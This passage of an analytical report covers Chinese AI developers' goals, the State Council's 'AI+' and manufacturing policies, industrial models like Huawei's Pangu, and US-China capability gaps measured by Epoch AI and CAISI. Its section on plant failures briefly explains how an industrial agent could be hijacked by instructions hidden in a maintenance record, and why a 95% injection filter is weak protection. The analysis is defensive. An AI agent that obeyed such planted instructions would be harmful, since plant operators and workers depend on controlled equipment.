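Liang wants revenue too, mainly so that the company can survive and continue its research. He spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. He thought that selling access to the existing models would support a listed company even if technical progress stopped. He is less interested in consumers, and ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he also told investors the company would probably keep its best models open, which he considered compatible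 with making money. Many businesses would rather pay DeepSeek to run a model than run it themselves.

Liang's target for catching up with American laboratories is surprisingly modest. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leaders and aims to narrow the gap to three to six months, which would still leave it behind. Liang blamed the gap on computing resources, so the target may reflect what he thinks DeepSeek can do with the chips it can get.

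### Moonshot and the other developers

Yang Zhilin has been more willing to talk about overtaking the Americans. In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he described Moonshot as a mixture of OpenAI's technological idealism and ByteDance's approach to business. The interview's title was a question about how a new AGI company could surpass OpenAI. Yang's answer in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* was technical vision, by which he meant a leader who can make technical judgements and act on them decisively.

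In July 2026, just after the release of Kimi K3, Yang told the Chinese site GeekPark that ChatGPT had only combined existing techniques, according to عرب 48's *مطور "كيمي K3": "أوبن إيه آي" لم تبتكر جديدًا* (2026). Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but in his view its organisation kept it from building ChatGPT. Yang believes that AGI will require a new kind of organisation and that open models are the most effective way to speed up AGI's development. He has a commercial interest in the second claim, since Moonshot's leading models are open.

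Published accounts show that Zhipu and MiniMax spend several times their revenue on research, which suggests that early profit is not their main aim. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes a wider effort, which includes Alibaba, to narrow the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic by building much larger models.

A startup can talk about AGI without spending money on it, and the talk helps attract researchers and investors. Liang's commitment is more credible than most because he has invested heavily in DeepSeek himself. Other developers may mean something less dramatic by the term. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in which people at Chinese laboratories said that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work" and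 treated it as one long-term goal among several. A founder who defines AGI that way could see little difference between pursuing it and pursuing paying customers.

### The State Council's "AI+" opinions

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI+" opinions on 26 August 2025. Such opinions set priorities for ministries and local governments, which then write their own plans. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025).

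The State Council wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants adoption of "new generation" smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. It doesn't say whether the percentages refer to people, households or companies. Its examples of smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so ordinary phone upgrades could take the country a long way towards 70% without changing how factories work.

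Model development appears later, among the supporting measures. The State Council promises to support basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training, AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. For funding, it wants more "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait years for a return) and more use of government procurement.

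Ministries have since written plans for individual sectors. CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) covers energy, and CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) covers education. The manufacturing plan is the most relevant to industrial models.

### The "AI + Manufacturing" targets

Eight government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wrote the manufacturing plan in December 2025 and posted it on 7 January 2026. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) contains numerical targets for 2027.

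| What the ministries want | Number by 2027 | What the main text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 | How much use counts as deep |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 | What makes an agent high-level |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 | How large they must be |
| Typical application scenarios in wide use | 500 | How many factories must adopt each one |
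| Benchmark enterprises | 1,000 | What a company must achieve to be chosen |
| Companies that dominate a global "ecosystem" | 2 to 3 | How to judge dominance |

The ministries also want industrial models for every sector, but do not say how many. An appendix describes what these models should do. In steelmaking, for example, they should monitor equipment, predict product quality, trace defects and adjust production schedules. In cement, they should help control the kiln and predict the product's strength.

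Several of the policy's measures make it cheaper to try AI. The ministries encourage local governments to give companies compute vouchers, which pay for computing power, and model vouchers, which pay for access to a model. The ministries set no amounts and promise no central money for the vouchers, so a factory in a rich city will probably get more help than one in a poor county. Vouchers can bring model developers new customers, but they also make demand harder to judge, because a factory may try a subsidised model that it would never buy at full price.

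National pilot bases are meant to make it easier to move from a demonstration to a working production line. In Chinese industry, pilot testing is the stage between the laboratory and full production. Companies are supposed to pool resources there and develop systems that other factories can copy. The ministries also plan to use existing policies that favour the first buyers of new equipment, materials and software, who would otherwise bear most of the risk.

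State-owned companies may be the most useful policy instrument. The ministries want them to experiment with AI first and to open their operations to its large-scale use. One of the eight issuing bodies supervises the largest state-owned companies, so their managers have good reason to comply, whether or not a model saves them money. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested in DeepSeek in June, is supposed to attract other investors to promising projects.

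OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* treats the "AI+" opinions as a clear sign of what will follow, citing Beijing's record with earlier programmes such as Made in China 2025. The opinions are a reasonable guide to where officials will direct money and attention, but a government can carry out a plan without getting the results it wanted. Officials can certify for themselves that most of the manufacturing targets have been met. For example, a ministry could name 1,000 benchmark enterprises on schedule even if none of them produced more steel or fewer faulty parts.

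### A race to AGI or a push for adoption?

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing the United States to AGI or concentrating on spreading AI through its economy. The answer affects how much Beijing should care about being a few months behind the best American models, and how American officials should respond.

The written targets better fit the second view, often called the diffusion reading. *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth* (2025), an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, presents "AI Plus" as a programme for growth, productivity and better government. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, finds further support in Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference, which put openness at the centre of China's AI strategy. She argues that a government with this strategy implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could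 be decisive.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. "AI+" is an adoption policy, so its targets would be expected to concern adoption, and Beijing could be pursuing AGI through other programmes. Xi spoke at a conference where China was also promoting a new international AI organisation to developing countries. A speech about sharing AI suited that purpose, whatever he privately thought of the race.

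Supporters of the frontier reading can point to the founders, who have said for years that they want AGI, and to the state fund's investment in DeepSeek. The State Council's support for very large computing clusters also fits, although serving millions of users takes a great deal of computing too. Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. A government that wanted only to spread AI through its own economy would have less reason to keep its best models from foreigners. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He suggests the leaders may not have known about the proposal, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than a general move away from open weights.

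A third possibility is that the companies and the state want different things. In the leaked transcript, Liang gives low priority to specialised agents for fields such as finance and medicine, preferring a general-purpose agent and coding. The ministries want specialised models for every branch of manufacturing. They also want new laboratories to study world models, which simulate physical environments, while Liang reportedly considers them peripheral to DeepSeek's work. According to Graylin, central and local governments are seeking shares in startups, but companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Local officials also have little reason to care whether DeepSeek is three or 18 months behind OpenAI, because they answer for jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability.

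DeepSeek's independence depends partly on whether it expects the state to rescue it. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but Graylin reports that the company's valuation rests partly on an expectation of state backing. ChinaTalk advises against taking Liang literally, and he had a reason to assure investors that he would be careful with their money. The state's small shareholding does not indicate what the government would do in a crisis.

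The third view fits the evidence best, although the two sides' goals are compatible for now. Industrial models depend on capable general ones, which DeepSeek gives away. Liang also seems willing to help Beijing achieve technological independence. ChinaTalk reports that he bought Huawei chips mainly to support the domestic hardware industry. The goals are most likely to conflict over scarce computing power, because a chip that is training DeepSeek's next model cannot run an agent in a cement plant at the same time.

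## Industrial models in factories, mines and power grids

Conch Cement uses a Huawei model to predict how strong its clinker will be after three days and after 28. Clinker is the burnt limestone and clay that mills grind into cement. According to Huawei Cloud (2025), the forecasts help Conch choose its raw materials and put more construction waste into the mix without lowering quality. A laboratory can measure the same strength, but the 28-day result arrives after the kiln has produced another four weeks of clinker.

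Many industrial models predict a number or recognise a fault, often from sensor readings and images, and some hardly handle language. Chinese suppliers still sell them as "large models", so the term covers anything from a chatbot for engineers to a program that forecasts the temperature of molten iron.

### How engineers build an industrial model

Huawei, for example, sells its Pangu models in layers that roughly match the stages of the work. Jiemian's *Huawei launches Pangu Large Model 3.0* describes the three layers of the version released in July 2023. The bottom layer has five general base models, for language, images, mixed data such as text with pictures, prediction, and scientific computing. The middle layer has models for industries such as mining or finance, which engineers can train on public data or a customer's own. The top layer has models for a single job, such as screening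 drugs or answering a government hotline. Huawei calls this design "5+N+X" in an announcement carried by IT-Online.

A company adapting a base model must first collect its own data, which can be the hardest part. When the state oil company CNPC began building its Kunlun model, its documents were scattered across subsidiaries and individual computers, according to GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025), a collection of case studies from Chinese telecoms operators. Engineers then clean the data, label examples and decide how much of each kind to use. Huawei Cloud's *盘古大模型 产品介绍* (2025), the product introduction for Pangu, describes a tool that uses the model to suggest labels for text and images, which reduces manual work.

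Next, engineers can continue pretraining the model on the industry's own material so that it learns the vocabulary and typical patterns. They then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task, paired with the right answers. In a steelworks, these might be photographs of steel plate on which an inspector has marked the cracks.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of computing power. A less demanding method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, one layer of a model might have a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and one 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two narrow tables contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. For one Pangu language model, Huawei Cloud lists a minimum of 64 training units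 for full fine-tuning and eight for LoRA.

Retrieval gives a model access to manuals and maintenance records without further training. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, ranks them, and passes the best ones to the model with the question. The factory can replace an outdated manual without retraining the model. The ministries' guidelines for manufacturers, in CSET's translation, recommend starting with retrieval and well-written prompts, then trying a method like LoRA, and only then full fine-tuning.

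Language models are poor at reading vibrations or measuring cracks, so engineers usually connect them to smaller specialised models. At CNPC's crude oil distillation units, one model forecasts temperatures and other values, and the system warns operators of anything unusual and tries to find the cause. A multimodal model answers operators' questions about procedures.

The guidelines recommend training in the cloud but running lightweight models close to the machines, where a slow answer may be useless. Compressing the models makes them easier to run there. Pangu's smaller language model has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts that to 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy.

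The newest step is to add agents that act in a company's software. Huawei offers two kinds. In one, the model plans the work and chooses which tools to use. In the other, engineers lay out a fixed sequence of steps, and the model performs only some of them. In one such sequence, a program reads the stock level, a rule checks whether it has fallen below a threshold, and the agent orders more parts. In its product description, Huawei recommends fixed sequences for complicated rules because they are more stable, and says they also keep a model's fabrications out of important decisions. Huawei's example is loan approvals, but the advice seems even more relevant to a chemical plant.

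### Pangu from the coal mine to the open model

Pangu's first commercial customer was Shandong Energy Group, a coal producer. Wodecki reported in *Huawei Unveils Industrial Large Language Models* (2023) that a mine in Jinan would use the model to monitor the transport of large coal blocks and anchors. TechNode lists 21 uses, including tunnelling, coal washing and the prevention of coal bumps (sudden, violent bursts of coal in a mine). At the time, however, Huawei, Shandong Energy and their partner Yunding Technology had only pilot-tested the model and were still adapting it for industrial use, so the list mostly described plans.

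Huawei released version 5.5 in June 2025. Its largest language model had 718 billion parameters divided among 256 "experts", parts of the network, and used only some of them for any given piece of text. The new prediction model was probably more important for factories. It combines tables of process settings, equipment readings over time and inspection images, all of which steelworks produce in large quantities. Huawei also used an image generator to create artificial pictures of rare faults in coal mines, oil facilities and transport. Well-run plants have few real examples for training, but artificial ones can only cover faults that somebody has thought of.

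Huawei said customers had used Pangu in more than 500 scenarios across over 30 industries, and Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* repeats these numbers. A "scenario" can be a blast furnace or a tool for summarising meetings, so the count indicates variety more than impact. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, claimed that Pangu ranked alongside models from OpenAI and DeepSeek in recent tests, according to Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5* (2025). Those tests covered reasoning, mathematics, programming and tool use, not industrial tasks.

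Huawei's industrial customers can use models other than Pangu. By September 2025, Huawei's platform also offered DeepSeek and Qwen models, and Huawei Cloud (2026) announced a coding tool that works with Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as Huawei's own models. Huawei can earn money from computing whichever model a customer picks.

Pangu had lost some of its reputation by then. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) describes an attempt to restore its profile in a tougher market. Yu, a senior Huawei executive, took over the models in autumn 2025. At the launch of openPangu 2.0 in June 2026, he said that Huawei had been a pioneer but admitted that it had then not done the job well, according to etnet's *《華為動向》華為發布開源盤古2.0模型* (2026). He promised to make Pangu the best in China and eventually the world. Pro, the larger of the two new models,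 had 505 billion parameters, fewer than its 2025 predecessor. Yu explained that much of Huawei's computing power went to other Chinese companies, which left little for its own models.

Huawei released Pro's weights on 31 July. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) says the technical report doesn't compare Pro with other companies' models, and that Pro still trails the best models in complex software engineering.

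Its replacement, openPangu-2.1-Pro, came out on 15 November. ITHome's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026) lists improvements in agents, in coding for Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system and chips, and in running speed, none of them specific to heavy industry. Huawei Cloud had announced on 1 November that it would stop selling both 2.0 models, and withdrew them on the 30th. Some reports took this to mean the end of Pangu on Huawei's cloud, but 日照新闻网's *华为云即将于本月中旬上线openPangu-2.1-Pro旗舰模型* (2026) called this a misreading. A factory whose software relied on the hosted 2.0 models had about a month to switch, which is short for an industry that runs machines for decades. A company that had downloaded the open weights could keep using them.

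### Current deployments

The state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that Anhui province published a list of nine industrial models and 26 agents at a manufacturing convention in Hefei in September 2026. Three local companies gave figures for their own systems. The table adds results that Huawei and China Mobile have published for larger state-owned customers.

| Company | What the model does | Reported result | Source of the figure |
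|---|---|---|---|
| Chery (AutoMind) | Tasks in design, production, supply and sales | Over 150 scenarios; more than 14,000 tasks a day | Chery, in Global Times |
| Ling Yang, backed by iFlytek (version 3.5) | Forecasts electricity prices | Average accuracy above 85% | Ling Yang, in Global Times |
| Zetatech (Zhexue) | Finds causes of lower yield in chip, solar and display plants | Flags a fall in a tool's yield from 99.5% to 99.2% | Zetatech, in Global Times |
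| CNPC (Kunlun) | Inspects oil pipelines for cracks | About 40% more efficient; 25% less manual work | Huawei Cloud |
| CNPC (Kunlun) | Assists operators of distillation units | "Fidelity accuracy" above 95.5% | China Mobile, in GSMA |
| Baowu Steel | Keeps molten iron at the right temperature | 2 kg less fuel per ton of iron | Huawei Cloud |
| Aluminum Corporation of China, Yunnan | Predicts what smelting cells need | 26 million kWh saved a year | Huawei Cloud |
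| Tianjin Energy | Forecasts demand for heating | 10% less energy | Huawei Cloud |

Every result in the table comes from a company that sells or uses the system. Chery's employees have created over 5,000 "digital employees" on its platform, so 14,000 tasks a day works out to fewer than three for each one. Luo Rui, who runs the carmaker's AI research institute, said Chery used to count how often people asked the AI questions and now counts the work it has done. That is a better measure, but a task could be translating an email or redesigning a part, and the total doesn't show how much time was saved.

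Ling Yang's 85% figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If it means that forecasts miss the actual price by 15% on average, a power company could compare that with the error from assuming tomorrow's price will equal today's. In a calm market, that crude method might do almost as well. Another power company, Shenzhen Energy, uses Pangu to forecast the output of wind and solar plants. These systems inform decisions about buying and generating electricity, a much more limited role than switching power lines on and off.

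Accounts differ on who supplied Kunlun. Huawei says that CNPC, the parent of PetroChina, built Kunlun on Pangu and uses it in more than 100 fields. China Mobile says its energy model is the technical foundation, and reports an 80-billion-parameter model and 12 "high-value" scenarios after a year's work. Both may be right, since Kunlun's platform manages models from several vendors. Some of Kunlun's uses have little to do with refining. One program writes marketing messages and good-morning greetings for customer groups linked to more than 20,000 petrol stations.

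Baowu's result is the easiest to relate to a physical process. Huawei says the model saves 2 kg of fuel per ton of iron and 20 tons per furnace per day, which implies a furnace that makes 10,000 tons of iron a day. The daily figure is just the per-ton figure multiplied by output, so it isn't extra evidence. Blast furnaces burn several hundred kilograms of coke and coal for each ton of iron, and a change in the quality of the ore or coke could easily produce or hide a 2 kg saving.

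A convincing test would compare similar furnaces over the same months, some with the model and some without, preferably choosing at random which get it first. The ministries' guidelines are less demanding, but they tell companies to try models in real production and to measure pass rates, missed warnings and false alarms. The ministries also want official rankings of models, with results published regularly. Rankings could help a steelworks choose a supplier, but they would not show how much fuel the plant would save.

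### What a 95% detection rate means

Suppose a factory makes 1,000,000 parts, of which 0.1% are defective. A detector that catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good parts would flag 950 defective parts and 9,990 good ones.

In a batch of one million parts, 1,000 are defective, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 good parts, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. An inspector who checks a flagged part will usually find nothing wrong with it, because good parts are far more common than defective ones.

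The detector could still be very useful. If people previously had to inspect every part, they now check about 11,000 instead of a million. But if the factory scraps everything the detector flags, it will throw away more than ten good parts for every defective one. The detector will also miss 50 defective parts, which may be acceptable for buttons but not for brakes.

Overall accuracy is even easier to misread. This detector classifies 98.996% of parts correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly and catch no defects. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of defects the detector catches, what share of good parts it wrongly flags, and how common defects are in the factory. If the vendor tested the detector on photographs in which half the parts were defective, a much larger share of its alarms will be false on a real production line.

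Huawei makes a similar claim about railway inspection, saying that Pangu can filter out 95% of fault-free images of trains so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest. With a million images and the same 0.1% fault rate, it would remove about 949,000 good images and leave inspectors about 50,000 good ones, plus any faulty ones it had kept. That would save a lot of work, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how many faulty images the model discards by mistake. Those mistakes are dangerous because nobody looks at the discarded images again.

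The amount of data also matters. In Zetatech's example, yield falls from 99.5% to 99.2%, which means eight bad items per thousand instead of five. Chance alone commonly moves the count in a batch of 1,000 up or down by two or more, so eight bad items are very weak evidence of a fault. In 10,000 items, the expected number rises from 50 to 80, far more than chance would normally explain. A system that reacts after 1,000 items will often send engineers to a machine that is working normally, but one that waits for 10,000 will let a failing machine produce more scrap.

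### Black Lake and Siemens

Black Lake Technologies, a Shanghai startup also known as Heihu, sells software to small and medium-sized factories. Its founder, Zhou Yuxiang, had earlier tried to sell data analysis to manufacturers but found that many had essentially no data to analyse, according to TechNode's *Eight Years, Two Tech Booms, One Factory Problem* (2026). So Black Lake started by helping factories record what happened on the shop floor. The World Economic Forum's *Black Lake* describes the software as an online service that workers use on tablets and computers.

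Black Lake has since added agents that plan production, prepare quotes and check quality. One reads a customer's technical drawing and works out how to make the part. The company says this takes about a minute, instead of hours by hand, with accuracy above 95%. If that means the agent gets up to one drawing in 20 wrong, an experienced engineer still has to check every result, and the time saved depends on how long the checking takes.

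Black Lake's business appears healthier than those of the general model developers. The company told Yicai Global that it had become profitable and that annual revenue was growing by more than 60% (*China's Heihu Network Raises USD146.5 Million to Hasten Industrial AI Deployment*). It raised the USD146.5 million in April 2026 without naming the investors. Zhou also said that AI-related revenue had grown significantly since the start of the year and that customers were deciding more quickly, according to DIGITIMES. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the profit comes from AI and how much from the older software. Zhou said in an article reposted by BCCCI that Black Lake had served 30,000 of China's 5 million factories, which is 0.6% of them.

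Large customers often need custom work. For Kunlun, China Mobile charges standard prices for ready-made products but bills custom development, project management and maintenance by the amount of work. This is closer to engineering consultancy than to selling access to a chatbot, and it is harder to expand because each new refinery needs more engineers. Cheng (2026), in *Can industrial AI companies carry Hong Kong’s next IPO wave?*, expects investors to demand proof that industrial AI companies can deploy their products at scale and generate cash.

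The German engineering group Siemens competes in the same market and makes many of the controllers that run production lines. Its Industrial Copilot, developed with Microsoft, helps engineers write code for them. Siemens equipment is therefore already part of many plants' control systems, while Huawei and China Mobile start with models and computing power and often have to connect them to other companies' machines. The Chinese suppliers have a different sales advantage, because Beijing has told their large state-owned customers to experiment with AI.

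### When a model fails in a plant

In a refinery, a mistake in a language model's answer could lead an operator to open the wrong valve. CNPC's assistant answers questions about accident plans and about starting and stopping the distillation units, when a missing step could be dangerous. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a procedure, but the model can still combine two genuine passages wrongly or use a manual for an older version of the equipment.

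Prediction and vision models are trained on a plant's past data, so a new type of ore or a replacement sensor can make them less accurate without any obvious sign. Serious accidents are rare, so the training data contain few examples of them. Frequent false alarms are also a safety problem, because operators who have checked many of them will probably check the next alarm less carefully.

The danger increases when the model can act. A system that only advises an operator, as CNPC's does when it warns of fluctuations, leaves a person to judge the advice. An agent that can change a temperature or a machine's speed removes that check unless someone has to approve each change. The ministries want more autonomous agents in machine tools and industrial robots. For electronics factories, they also want AI to make adjustments within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve. Engineers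 would have to set limits in advance, and the plant would need a separate shutdown system that works whatever the agent does.

The same policy advises companies to begin with management and design, and to introduce AI into production gradually. It encourages regular tests for hallucination (confident but false output), accuracy and robustness, and filters to block malicious commands and abnormal outputs. But it treats agents' identities and access rights as something to "explore", while calling for 1,000 high-level industrial agents by 2027. Deploying agents before settling their access rights is risky, because those rights determine how much damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do.

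An attacker might hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, such as a maintenance record. Huawei sells a filter that it says detects over 95% of these "prompt injections". If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter like this is useful, but it is not enough protection for an agent that controls a furnace.

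Responsibility for an accident could be difficult to assign. Kunlun involves CNPC, China Mobile and Huawei, which describes itself as a participant, and an investigation would also involve the companies that made the sensors and control systems. The ministries' guidelines say that enterprises bear the "main responsibility", but that passage is about how they manage the adoption of AI and does not settle who would be liable for an explosion. Huawei Cloud's *Legal Clauses* make customers solely responsible for the consequences of deleting or changing their own data, which is much narrower than liability for an accident.

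Much may therefore depend on the contract. Huawei's product description for Pangu states that nothing in it is a warranty unless a contract provides otherwise, so a factory that relies on an advertised detection rate should have that rate written into its agreement. It should also keep the sensor readings, the model's output and a record of which version was running, because investigators cannot easily test a model that its supplier no longer runs. Huawei Cloud withdrew openPangu-2.0-Pro four months after its release.

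## Capability tests: how far Chinese models trail US ones

Most estimates made during 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Analysts can reach estimates at either end of that range for the same models because they choose different tests and convert scores into months differently.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing the best models once they answer almost everything correctly. Epoch links older, easier tests with newer, harder ones so that it can compare models released years apart. It set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 a score of 150. Since September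 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, according to Epoch's later scores.

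To get these figures, Epoch takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the leading US model scored no higher. The time between the two days is the lag. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

### Two ways to turn points into months

Epoch measures the lag from the date when US models passed the Chinese score. An analyst can also estimate it by dividing the gap in points by the frontier's usual rate of improvement.

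If a Chinese model scores 155 in early September 2026, when the US frontier stands at 167, there are two ways to calculate its lag. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, was the first US model to beat 155 by more than a point, and counting from its release gives a lag of seven months. Dividing the 12-point gap by 14 points a year gives about ten months.

The answers differ because the frontier does not rise at a steady speed. In this example it gained 12 points in seven months, well above its usual pace. Looking back measures how long ago the frontier reached the Chinese model's level, while dividing the gap by the usual pace estimates how long a developer moving at that pace would need to reach today's frontier.

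Measuring the lag by looking back is also sensitive to small choices. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 in December 2025, which Epoch would count as a tie with 155. Without the tie rule, the US would have passed 155 two months earlier, and the lag would be almost nine months. The 0.07-point difference is far smaller than the margin of error on these scores, which is usually two points or more in each direction.

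New models come out every few weeks or months, so there is rarely a US model with exactly the same score as a given Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores and compare the lines, which makes the result depend less on individual release dates.

The table applies both methods to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, with each lag measured on the Chinese model's release date.

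| Chinese model | Release | Score | Best US score at the time | Lag by looking back | Lag by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.9 months | 3.6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 5.7 months | 5.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 6.5 months | 10.7 months |
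| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 161.7 | 5.2 months | 7.0 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 6.2 months | 6.3 months |

A single US release can change a model's estimated lag by months under the division method. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. Without that release, V4 Pro's lag would have been 8.1 months by division instead of 10.7, but still 6.5 by looking back. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table for which the two methods agree exactly, partly by luck. Epoch's 90% interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so even if the US scores were exact, its lag by looking back could be anything from just under three months to just over five.

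A Chinese model's lag is also at its smallest on the day it is released. Its score stays fixed as time passes, so Kimi K3's lag, measured by looking back, had grown to 5.9 months by 1 September.

R1's lag of about five weeks is shorter than the four-month minimum Epoch calculated. R1 came out roughly four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024. Epoch's earlier scores presumably placed those models above R1, while its later scores place them below it.

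In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. This gap is closely related to the US-China gap because nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights when Epoch compared the two countries. The figures "four months" and "seven months" could describe the same set of scores.

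### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests instead of collecting published scores. It is not a neutral party, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. But it publishes the results of each test and says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. The evaluators treated models like students taking an exam. Their statistical method, item response theory, gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is

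p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together, based on which models solved which tasks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI reports the results on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999, would succeed about 76% of the time.

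DeepSeek reported that, on the benchmarks it selected, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. The results therefore differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI counted different tests.

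Like CAISI, Epoch places V4 Pro close to GPT-5, with index scores of 149.2 and 150.0. The two organisations still report different lags because they count from different dates. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5, while Epoch counts from October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro became the first US model to beat V4 Pro's score by more than a point. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 score higher on Epoch's index, by less than the margin of error.

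Two months later, Zhipu released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Zhipu had claimed that its coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of CAISI's own.

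### Why the lag depends on the task

Chinese models come close to American ones on exam questions but trail them by much more on some practical tasks, as CAISI's scores for three models show.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 100% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 95.5% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
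| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 81.0% | 75.3% | 73.6% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 78.0% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking challenges | 70.5% | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into a working attack | 40.7% | 21.4% | – |

The first two tests now barely distinguish between strong models. V4 Pro scored only five percentage points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA, but it gave about twice as many wrong answers.

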